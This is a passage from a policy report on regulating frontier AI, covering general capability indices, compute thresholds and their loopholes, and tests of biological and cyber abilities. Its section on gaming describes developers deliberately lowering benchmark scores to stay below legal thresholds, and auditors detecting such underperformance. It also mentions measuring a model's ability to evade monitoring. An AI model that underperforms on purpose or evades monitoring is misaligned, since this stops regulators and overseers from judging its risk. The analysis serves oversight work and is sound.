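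Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* then analysed the data behind the ECI. The first component gave positive weight to tests as different as graduate science questions and programming. The second favoured models that were good at using computers and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, hence "Claudiness". Epoch AI had to fill gaps in the data with estimates from similar models, and the second component was only borderline statistically significant. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) has one of the larger samples among newer studies.

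| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 models, 27 tasks | Three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 models, 12 tests | One factor, 65.6% of variance |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Models with at least 8 scores, on tests from 2023 onwards | First component, about half of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 tests | One factor, 75% of variance |
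| Kearns | Models on the Open LLM Leaderboard | One factor, 72% of shared variance |
| Maimon and colleagues, 2026 | 60 models, 44 tests | Eight factors |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 tests | First component, 79.4% of variance |

Most of these studies found one dominant factor, but they differ on how many smaller ones there are. Part of this difference comes from the statistical rules for deciding when a factor is real. The *ADELE technical blog* also points to the choice of tests, since the right set for AI may differ from the one psychologists assembled for people.

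The results also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that a wide spread of release dates raises such figures. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, for example, will rank below a 2025 model on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. After Zhu adjusted every score for date, the factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Even so, for a regulator comparing models released this autumn, the general factor will probably be less dominant than the headline figures suggest.

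Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why the factor exists. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks, so improving that ability makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they improve them all at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so the percentages don't show which explanation is correct. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

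This is probably the most important uncertainty for a general trigger. A model that was brilliant at virology and mediocre at everything else would be hard to build if the correlation between abilities is deep, but if the correlation is contingent, a company could build one by spending its money differently.

### General scores and tests of danger

The common factor comes mostly from tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so researchers still have to check whether it extends to dangerous abilities. In an early study, *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared general scores with safety benchmarks. Their general score for 26 chat models was the first principal component of results on twelve ordinary tests, and it explained 70.8% of the variance in those results. They then calculated the rank correlation between this general score and each safety benchmark, on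 which higher results always meant safer.

Scores on tests of knowledge correlated strongly with the general score, at 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.78 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. On tests of behaviour, however, the correlation was −0.67 for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Correlations for three measures of social bias ranged from −0.37 to 0.33.

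GPQA is the closest of these to a dangerous ability, since someone making a biological weapon would need advanced biology. But knowing biology doesn't mean knowing how to misuse it. *FUSE* (2026) has 3,773 knowledge questions on biology and chemistry, of which 3,469 cover general science that a weapon-maker would need as background. Models were up to 16.8 percentage points less accurate on a subset of 138 "enabling" questions than on the full set. *FUSE* concludes that general science scores overstate operational knowledge of hazards unless testers separate questions by how specific they are.

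That result concerns the models' level of ability, not their ranking. If every model lost 15 points on the harder questions, general science scores would still rank the models perfectly. But a threshold depends on the level. A regulator who knew only that one model was better at biology than another wouldn't know whether either could help a novice.

General ability is even more weakly linked to what models are willing to do. *PropensityBench* reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their general ability, as measured by users' votes on the website LMArena. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) plotted models' knowledge of biological hazards against how often they refused harmful questions, and the scatter suggested that the two might be independent. A general score might therefore help estimate how much a model knows about pathogens, but it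 would be a poor guide to whether the model will share that knowledge.

Cybersecurity has better data. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate index, the Cyber-ECI. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Extrapolating the hacking trend would therefore have badly underestimated Mythos Preview. A general index might still have predicted its hacking ability, because the model could have been ahead of the general trend as well.

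The Cyber-ECI mostly measures how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. Finding flaws is a different skill, and Epoch AI thought it was less clear how much Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models at that. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked software, and raised four false alarms. So even "cyber ability" is an average that can hide differences between skills.

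Comparisons of open-weight models, which anyone can download, suggest that general and cyber ability have moved roughly together. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on the ECI, its index of general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months on hacking tests for two recent models. The samples and tests differ, but a general score would have given a fair first estimate of the lag in cyber ability.

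### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves open

Suppose a general score had a correlation of 0.9 with some dangerous ability. This is a generous assumption, because the ECI's median correlation with the individual benchmarks that make it up is also 0.90, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96, according to Epoch AI.

A correlation of 0.9 means that the general score explains 81% of the variance in dangerous-ability scores (0.9 squared), leaving 19% as error. Predictions therefore typically miss by about 0.44 standard deviations, the square root of 0.19. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall within 1.96 times that, or plus or minus 0.85. A model one standard deviation above average on the general score would have a predicted dangerous-ability score 0.9 standard deviations above average, with a 95% range from 0.05 to 1.75. The model could therefore be anywhere from ordinary to among the most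 dangerous 4%.

Zhu's study gives a real example of about this size, although its benchmarks resemble paid professional work rather than test dangerous abilities. Zhu left out one of these benchmarks at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven tests. A simple average of those tests accounted for 77% of the variation. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations, so the 95% range was roughly plus or minus 0.93. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the error slightly, to 0.43, but the improvement disappeared with some prediction methods.

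The correlation also falls when a regulator looks only at frontier models, which are more alike. Suppose their general scores vary half as much as those in the full sample, while the relationship and the errors stay the same. Halving the spread divides the explained variance by four, from 0.81 to about 0.20. The error variance is still 0.19, so the general score now explains about 52% of the total variance of 0.39, which gives a correlation of about 0.72. Predictions for individual models are no worse than before, but the general score is much less useful for telling frontier models apart.

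A general score could work quite well as a generous filter for choosing which models to examine. It would be much worse as the final test for expensive safeguards, because many of the models it caught would not need them. If general scores and dangerous ability are bell-shaped and have a correlation of 0.9, a regulator who examines only the top tenth of models by general score would miss about three in ten of the models in the top tenth by dangerous ability. Examining the top fifth instead would miss only about one in ten.

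### Proposals for a general trigger

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, suggested using a general index in regulation. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* responded to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development.

Under one of its options, companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70%, on running models for outside customers. Another 25% might go to safety research that they published, which would leave little for building better models. The government would measure frontier capabilities with something like the ECI, preferably including private tests. It would use the index to adjust the minimum shares as capabilities changed, rather than to trigger rules at a set score.

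The essay also considers barring companies from using models above a certain ECI for AI research, but it favors a rule based on age. Companies could use only models that had finished training at least, perhaps, nine months earlier. This rule wouldn't require anyone to measure capability, and the AI Futures Project considers it simpler.

There is a good argument for using a general measure to control the pace of AI progress: the aim is to slow progress as a whole, which a list of weapons-related abilities doesn't measure. A general measure might also catch a danger that nobody had listed, if the danger grew with overall ability. The AI Futures Project still calls the pace of progress an "imperfect proxy" for what it cares about. Ideally, it would limit risk directly, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. It also suggests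 that the index might focus on risky capabilities such as AI research automation, which would bring it closer to the thresholds companies already have.

Other proposals define the frontier relative to the best models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes independent audits for developers of general-purpose AI whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, this definition wouldn't cover more companies simply because computing power became cheaper.

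An index could make "a year behind" more precise. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its Epoch Capabilities Index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the cutoff might be 14 points below the leader. But the four-month gap between open and closed models corresponds to an average of 8 points, which suggests that a year now corresponds to more than 14 points. A regulator would have to keep updating the cutoff. Leading open-weight models would count as frontier models under either cutoff.

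Under a relative definition, as under the European standard for high-impact capabilities, a dangerous model can stop qualifying merely because better ones appear. This matters less for Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to examine whole companies, because a leading company will usually have a newer model that still qualifies. It would matter a lot for a rule about securing a particular model's weights.

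### Gaming, units and specialists

Companies currently want high benchmark scores, and Epoch AI warns that they can optimise for particular tests, which makes the index overestimate some models' abilities. A legal threshold based on these scores would give companies a reason to score low.

A developer couldn't make a model look much weaker by faking poor results on a few tests. To lower its general score from 150 to 140, a model would have to drop from 72% to 25% on ARC-AGI, from 59% to 39% on WeirdML, and by corresponding amounts on dozens of other tests. If only some scores fell, the mismatch might alert an auditor. But a developer could lower all the scores together by limiting the model's reasoning time or giving it worse tools, and the results would look like those of a weaker model.

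The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance. They could train the model further on the relevant tasks to bring out hidden abilities, and use AI systems to check whether the company had trained it to do badly. Both methods require access to the company's internal models and research.

The arbitrary units need not prevent a legislature from setting a fixed threshold. It could adopt the current scale, set the line at 160, and need only a reliable ranking of models around that point. But the ranking can change, because Epoch AI fits all the data together and a model's ECI may shift slightly when new test results for other models are added. A company's model could therefore cross the line without any change to the model itself, unless the law fixed each model's score at release.

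Pacing AI progress is harder because it depends on the size of each step. Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equivalence comes partly from the S-shaped curve in the formula, and a different curve could stretch parts of the scale. When the ECI was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Steady growth in the ECI therefore meant roughly exponential growth in the time horizon, so an official told to halve the speed of AI progress would have to choose which measure to use.

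It is also unclear what a high score means in practice. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. Companies may also keep different versions of the index. According to the online note *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable to the public ones.

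Specialised models are the most serious problem for a trigger based on the index alone. Epoch AI acknowledges that they may receive low scores despite being very capable in their field. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI, so one that works only with DNA sequences and can't answer questions in English would probably not get a score at all. President Biden's executive order set a separate, much lower compute threshold for such models.

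Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can have a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155. The cybersecurity index, the Cyber-ECI, includes many tests that don't count towards the general index, and it covers some models that have no general score. A regulator could commission a similar index for biology. But a regulator that used one index for each danger would again be using dangerous-capability thresholds, though ones based on better statistics.

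### Predicting the next model

Correlations between abilities across past models hold for the kinds of models that companies chose to build. Most large developers have wanted a product that writes code, answers science questions and drafts letters, so those abilities have improved together. A company could break this pattern by training a model on a large collection of laboratory records. The model's general score might barely change while it became much better at helping people grow viruses.

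The next leading model will also probably be beyond the range of the data. A 95% range of plus or minus 0.85 applies only if the same straight line and the same scatter continue past the best model tested so far. There may be no data to check this, particularly if the tests are too easy. On several benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, scores were close to the maximum, which made a large difference in ability hard to see. Epoch AI could measure it only after researchers released harder tests.

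A prediction that is correct at release can later become wrong. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on one dangerous subject, and a regulator would learn almost nothing about the result from the model's score on fifty unrelated tests.

Researchers could measure some of this uncertainty directly. Zhu predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis, but for models from the same snapshot of one leaderboard. A more relevant study would use only models released before some date to predict the dangerous-ability scores of later models, and count how often the predictions were too low. The largest underestimates would matter more than the average error, because a single model far more dangerous than predicted from its general score could do the harm the threshold was supposed to prevent.

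## Studies of how well training compute tracks capability

One of the main reasons laws use training compute is that a company can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. Researchers have argued since 2024 about how well it indicates what a model can do, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports those who doubt that it is a good indicator.

### Counting the operations

A simple rule gives a good estimate for most language models:

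$$C \approx 6ND$$

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. When a model predicts a token during training, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND.

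Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released that December, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and the rule counts only those 37 billion. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25, far above the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, though it was trained with less than a tenth of the compute.

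A regulator can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' rated speed, and the fraction of that speed they reach. For example, 20,000 A100s running for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends requiring developers to provide both estimates. A large gap between the two could reveal a mistake or a false report.

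### Which models cross 10^25 and 10^26

Companies that release their models for download often publish the parameter and token counts, so outsiders can calculate the training compute. For closed models, outsiders usually have to guess. The figures below for Gemini Ultra and GPT-4o are estimates that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* took from Epoch AI's database.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
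|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google, 2023) | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | At most 10^26 | Not disclosed | No |
| Mythos and Fable (Anthropic, 2026) | Not disclosed | Very probably | Probably, on one outsider's guess |

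According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic disclosed a surprising figure in December: its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases "considerably less". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates the size of AI models, replied in the thread that Anthropic's statement covers most, but not all, of the Claude models it released this year. He thinks Mythos and Fable, and perhaps Opus 5.5, probably took more than 10^26 operations to train, and Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took fewer. He had previously guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, so even a careful outsider's estimate seems to have been too high by a factor of three or more.

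President Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute in 2023, when no public model had used that much. Three years later, some of the models that advanced the frontier fall below it. California's law probably still covers Anthropic as a company, because one model above the threshold is enough, but the law's duties for each frontier model wouldn't apply to models below the threshold.

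### The case for compute and Hooker's objections

Heim and Koessler favour compute because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it cheaply and early, and outsiders can verify the measurement. Compute also tracks cost, so a rule based on it falls mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

The best-known criticism is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in July 2024 when she led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Cohere's guide for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), draws on her essay. Cohere has an interest in the rules because it develops AI models, but anyone can check its examples.

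**Correlation with capability.** Hooker points out that small models increasingly beat large ones. One of Cohere's examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many parameters. The gap in training compute is smaller, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. The 6ND rule gives about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Llama used about a fifth of the compute. That's still a striking result for two models released seven months apart, and it fits Hooker's explanation that cleaner data, new architectures and better training after the main run can all improve a model without more compute.

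Heim and Koessler claim only that more compute produces a more capable model when the architecture and training algorithm stay the same, which these examples don't refute. But a regulator has to compare models built with different methods, by different companies and in different years. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, acknowledge that the correlation between compute and capability has weakened. They report that compute weakly predicts average performance across many tasks but doesn't reliably predict performance on any particular task, which would include a dangerous one such as helping a novice grow a virus.

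Cohere objects that nobody has settled how to count training operations. Heim and Koessler reply that the exact method isn't critical, because the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. That's a fair answer when two models' compute differs by a factor of ten, but it's much weaker if several companies have models just below 10^26 operations, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests may happen, because a twofold difference in the count would then decide whether a law applies.

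The largest disagreement about how to count training compute is whether to include compute used after the main training run. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended excluding it because it usually added around 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, and because developers repeat this work so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. The EU AI Act's recitals include it. In 2025, Erben and colleagues proposed counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to a deployed model's weights. By then, DeepSeek had spent roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model, R1, after the main run. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

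Training compute works very well for identifying early which models will cross a threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the main training run begins, a developer can be confident its model will cross the threshold. This gives the regulator time to prepare, though it can't learn much about a model's danger before the model exists.

Heim and Koessler are right that outsiders could verify compute, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report about themselves. None has an independent technical way to check those figures or find undeclared training runs. Cloud companies' billing records would help, but they don't cover developers' own data centres. Software can identify AI training from signs such as power use with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically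 tested it against developers trying to hide their training. Chips that securely count their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common enough to be useful.

Cohere also argues that risk depends on the training data, the safety work and how people use the model. Heim and Koessler agree, which is why they recommend compute only as a first filter. But they say Hooker lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribes existing rules.

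One objection in Cohere's guide was that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, so the rules could overlook immediate risks. This was wrong for the European threshold, which Gemini Ultra had passed in 2023 and Llama 3.1 405B passed in the month Cohere published the guide. The objection was much stronger for the 10^26 threshold.

Hooker's evidence is strongest against using compute to decide what a developer must do about a particular model, a use that Heim and Koessler also reject. Compute can still work as a filter if it correlates only weakly with capability, provided the filter catches the dangerous models. It fails if better methods allow those models to be trained with less compute than the threshold, so its reliability depends heavily on how fast the methods improve.

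### How quickly a fixed threshold loosens

Suppose training methods become three times as efficient every year. A model that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would need 3.3 × 10^24 in 2025 and 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026. If the legal threshold stayed at 10^25 FLOP, a developer in 2026 could stay just below it and still build a model that would have needed nearly 9 × 10^25 FLOP with 2024 methods.

Threefold a year is close to the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and co-authors found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. At that rate, a model trained with the threshold amount of compute would, after two years, match one that had previously needed eight times as much. The interval gives a range of about 3 to 28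 times.

Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, which implies faster progress. Erben and colleagues estimated that the actual number of operations grew four- to fivefold a year over the same period. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an efficiency gain of seven- to ninefold a year. At that rate, a fixed compute threshold would allow at least 49 times as much effective compute after two years. The comparison is rough because Anthropic made its estimate for a different purpose.

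Training efficiency may not improve at a single rate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a new architecture saves almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A regulator who measured progress with small experiments could therefore badly underestimate how much more capable the leading companies' models could become without crossing a compute threshold.

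OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs and better methods could each explain part of the change, and the loss figures alone don't separate them. But Anthropic's loss has also been falling, even though most of its models this year stayed at or below 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that better methods have contributed a lot at Anthropic.

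Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a company could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP, right at the American threshold.

Lifland and colleagues warn that companies could avoid SB 27's waiting period by doing AI research with new models below 10^25 FLOP. The same arithmetic applies here. If efficiency triples each year, a new model just under 10^25 FLOP would match one that took 2.3 × 10^25 nine months earlier, which is the length of the wait. If efficiency grows eightfold each year, it would match one that took 4.8 × 10^25. Neither rate would let the new model beat an older model of 10^26 FLOP, so the warning holds only if progress is even faster, the older models were well below 10^26, or companies have other ways of getting more from a small model.

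### How many models will pass each threshold

While better methods let capable models stay below a threshold, cheaper computing pushes more models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts the number of models above each threshold by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
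| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

For their forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning first projected that the world's total computing power for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that companies would use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, when most training compute went to the largest models.

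If the medians are right, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will grow five- or sixfold in less than four years, and the number above 10^26 will grow fortyfold. The second forecast looks doubtful now because it assumes that companies will keep putting their extra compute into bigger training runs, and Anthropic has apparently advanced the frontier with models mostly trained at or below 10^26. One company isn't enough to refute the forecast, particularly since Nesov expects Anthropic to start a much larger run in January 2027.

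The totals also aren't a direct count of the cases the law would cover. They may be too high because some models will be available only in China and the European Act may exempt image and video generators. They may be too low because the database behind the forecast contains only notable models, and because companies that modify another developer's model could have duties of their own.

### Capability that the count misses

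A developer can make a model more capable in several ways that add little or nothing to its training compute.

Reinforcement learning causes the largest known discrepancy. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss measures only how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports some of Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3.

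This also weakens the argument for compute, because Heim and Koessler reason from compute to loss and from loss to capability. A law can count the operations used for reinforcement learning, as the European Act does, but that doesn't fix the correlation between compute and capability, because an operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one used for training on text.

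Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. If a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 attempted a problem 1,000 times, writing 10,000 tokens each time, it would use 7.4 × 10^17 operations, less than a millionth of the compute used in training. Ansari suggests, using illustrative numbers, that an ability which would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that can reason at length and try repeatedly. No compute threshold in force includes the compute used to run a finished model.

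In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The recitals of the EU AI Act count the operations used to generate such data, but this adds very little. Generating a trillion tokens with a model of 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the Act's threshold. If a law also counted the large model's own training, almost any small company that trained a model on a leading chatbot's answers would exceed the threshold, which would defeat the purpose of exempting small companies.

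Fine-tuning has a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If DeepSeek-V3 gained that much, it would perform like a model trained with between 1.6 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and even if a fifth of R1's total compute came after the main run, the total would be only about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimates come from earlier techniques and nobody has measured R1 this way, but the example shows how a model could perform like those above the European threshold while its own training compute remained well below it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also fine-tune it, and governments may never hear about it.

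Decentralised training is more a problem of detection, because a developer that splits a training run among several cloud companies still performs all the operations, but no single provider sees the total. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this worry is misplaced, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it. That is plausible for a large American company, but less reassuring for a hostile state or for a threshold that companies can reach for tens of millions of dollars.

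### Moving the threshold

Erben and colleagues suggest raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that officials can examine each one properly, and they think 10^25 covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They recognise that better methods are a reason to lower it. The threshold has to fall if regulators want to keep covering the same level of capability, but it probably has to rise if they want to examine only the newest models with a fixed number of staff.

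The recommendation looks worse now than when it was made. If Europe had adopted it, the presumption of high-impact capabilities would probably not cover most of this year's Claude models. The Commission could still designate them individually, but it would first have to identify them, which was the purpose of the compute threshold.

A threshold could instead move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that this would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But one company could exempt its rivals' models by training a larger one. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's run in January 2027 might use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If so, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, exempting models below it that had not become any safer.

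Basing limits on pretraining loss instead of compute would solve part of the problem. A limit on loss wouldn't loosen as pretraining became more efficient, since the same compute would then produce a lower loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

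Kaplan welcomes the proposal but wouldn't rely on loss alone. A loss limit doesn't account for reinforcement learning and might encourage companies to do more of it, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour than other training. A company could also change its training in ways that made the loss look worse without weakening the model. This is a disadvantage compared with compute, which is harder to understate without giving something up.

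### Adding other criteria

Several proposals keep the compute threshold and add a way to catch models below it. Some versions of SB 1047 would also have covered models with capabilities similar to those expected of models above the threshold. Transformer calls that "a bit of a fudge" but accepts it because the field changes so quickly. Erben and colleagues would have regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This is meant to find companies that underreport, but it would also flag a company that reported its compute honestly and had found a much better method.

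Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Measuring overall capability could have distinguished o1 from GPT-4o. All three measures need a finished model, so they could supplement the early warning from training compute but not replace it.

These additions make the filter more accurate but somewhat less predictable. A start-up can easily work out that its model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but not whether a regulator would consider the model's abilities similar to those of a model five times as large.

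### Regulating by company

Governments could also impose duties on a company once its spending on AI research, or its total use of compute, passed some level. The duties would cover all its models, including small distilled ones and those it never releases, so there would be much less reason to argue over which operations count toward which model.

Transformer argues that the money spent on a model tracks its performance less well than compute does. That's a good reason not to replace a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with one of $50 million per model, but it doesn't settle whether to use spending thresholds for whole companies. A company that spends billions on AI research is a likely place for new dangers to appear first, whatever its latest model cost to train.

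Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use all their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% for research that makes models more capable and 19% for serving customers. Governments could then require companies to shift compute from this research to other uses. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. The estimate depends on many uncertain assumptions, but the disclosures would be useful even without the cap because they would show how much compute a company used for experiments and reinforcement learning, which the total for one training run may not reveal.

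Company tests have loopholes too. Lifland and colleagues warn that SB 27 counts only research spending on models above 10^25 FLOP towards its $1 billion cutoff. A company could do much of its research with smaller models and stay under the cutoff, so the bill's test for companies partly shares the weakness of its test for models. They also worry that start-ups could use the leading companies' models for AI research without any wait, and that the results would get back to those companies. Counting all AI research spending would close the first loophole. Closing the second would require rules on what companies may buy from or share with each other.

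A spending test also misses a small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model until it is dangerous. Changing the cutoff won't help much, because such a firm might spend less than a university department. Regulators could put duties on the developer that released the weights, or give themselves the power to designate a particular model after testing it.

California may cover small companies more directly. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Transformer's objection to having no filter applies here, because testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would mean thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly of harmless models, and could ruin many start-ups.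 A baseline that required small companies only to report serious incidents would cost them very little, but the state would learn that a small model was dangerous only after something had gone wrong.

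## Controlled tests of biological, cyber and autonomous abilities

An experiment can show whether a model would help somebody grow a virus, which can't be determined from the model's training compute. Researchers can recruit people who have never worked in a laboratory, give half of them the model, and compare how many in each half succeed. Because the threshold is for a specific danger, researchers don't have to agree on which tasks represent general intelligence.

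Researchers use three main test designs. The cheapest is a set of hard questions, which they give to a model and to human experts. In a simulated task, a model tries to achieve a goal, such as breaking into a mock computer network, and the testers check whether it succeeded. A randomised trial compares people who have a model with people who don't, so it's the only one of the three that directly measures uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance.

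### Questions for virologists

The best-known question set in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used a format in which each question has 4 to 10 statements and a model has to pick out all the true ones. A random guess would be right once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten, so luck can't explain a high score.

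On a virology test, the leading reasoning model of the time outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities, according to Zhang and colleagues, who cite the test's creators. The experts could look things up but couldn't ask colleagues or use AI.

The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Beam's testers used only the 107 questions that don't need images. This excluded more than 60% of the test, though a beginner in a real laboratory would often want to show the model a picture.

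As with Magic's programming test, a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that scores high contains knowledge useful to a weapon-maker, but a beginner might still be unable to get it out of the model or act on it.

### Novices with and without a model

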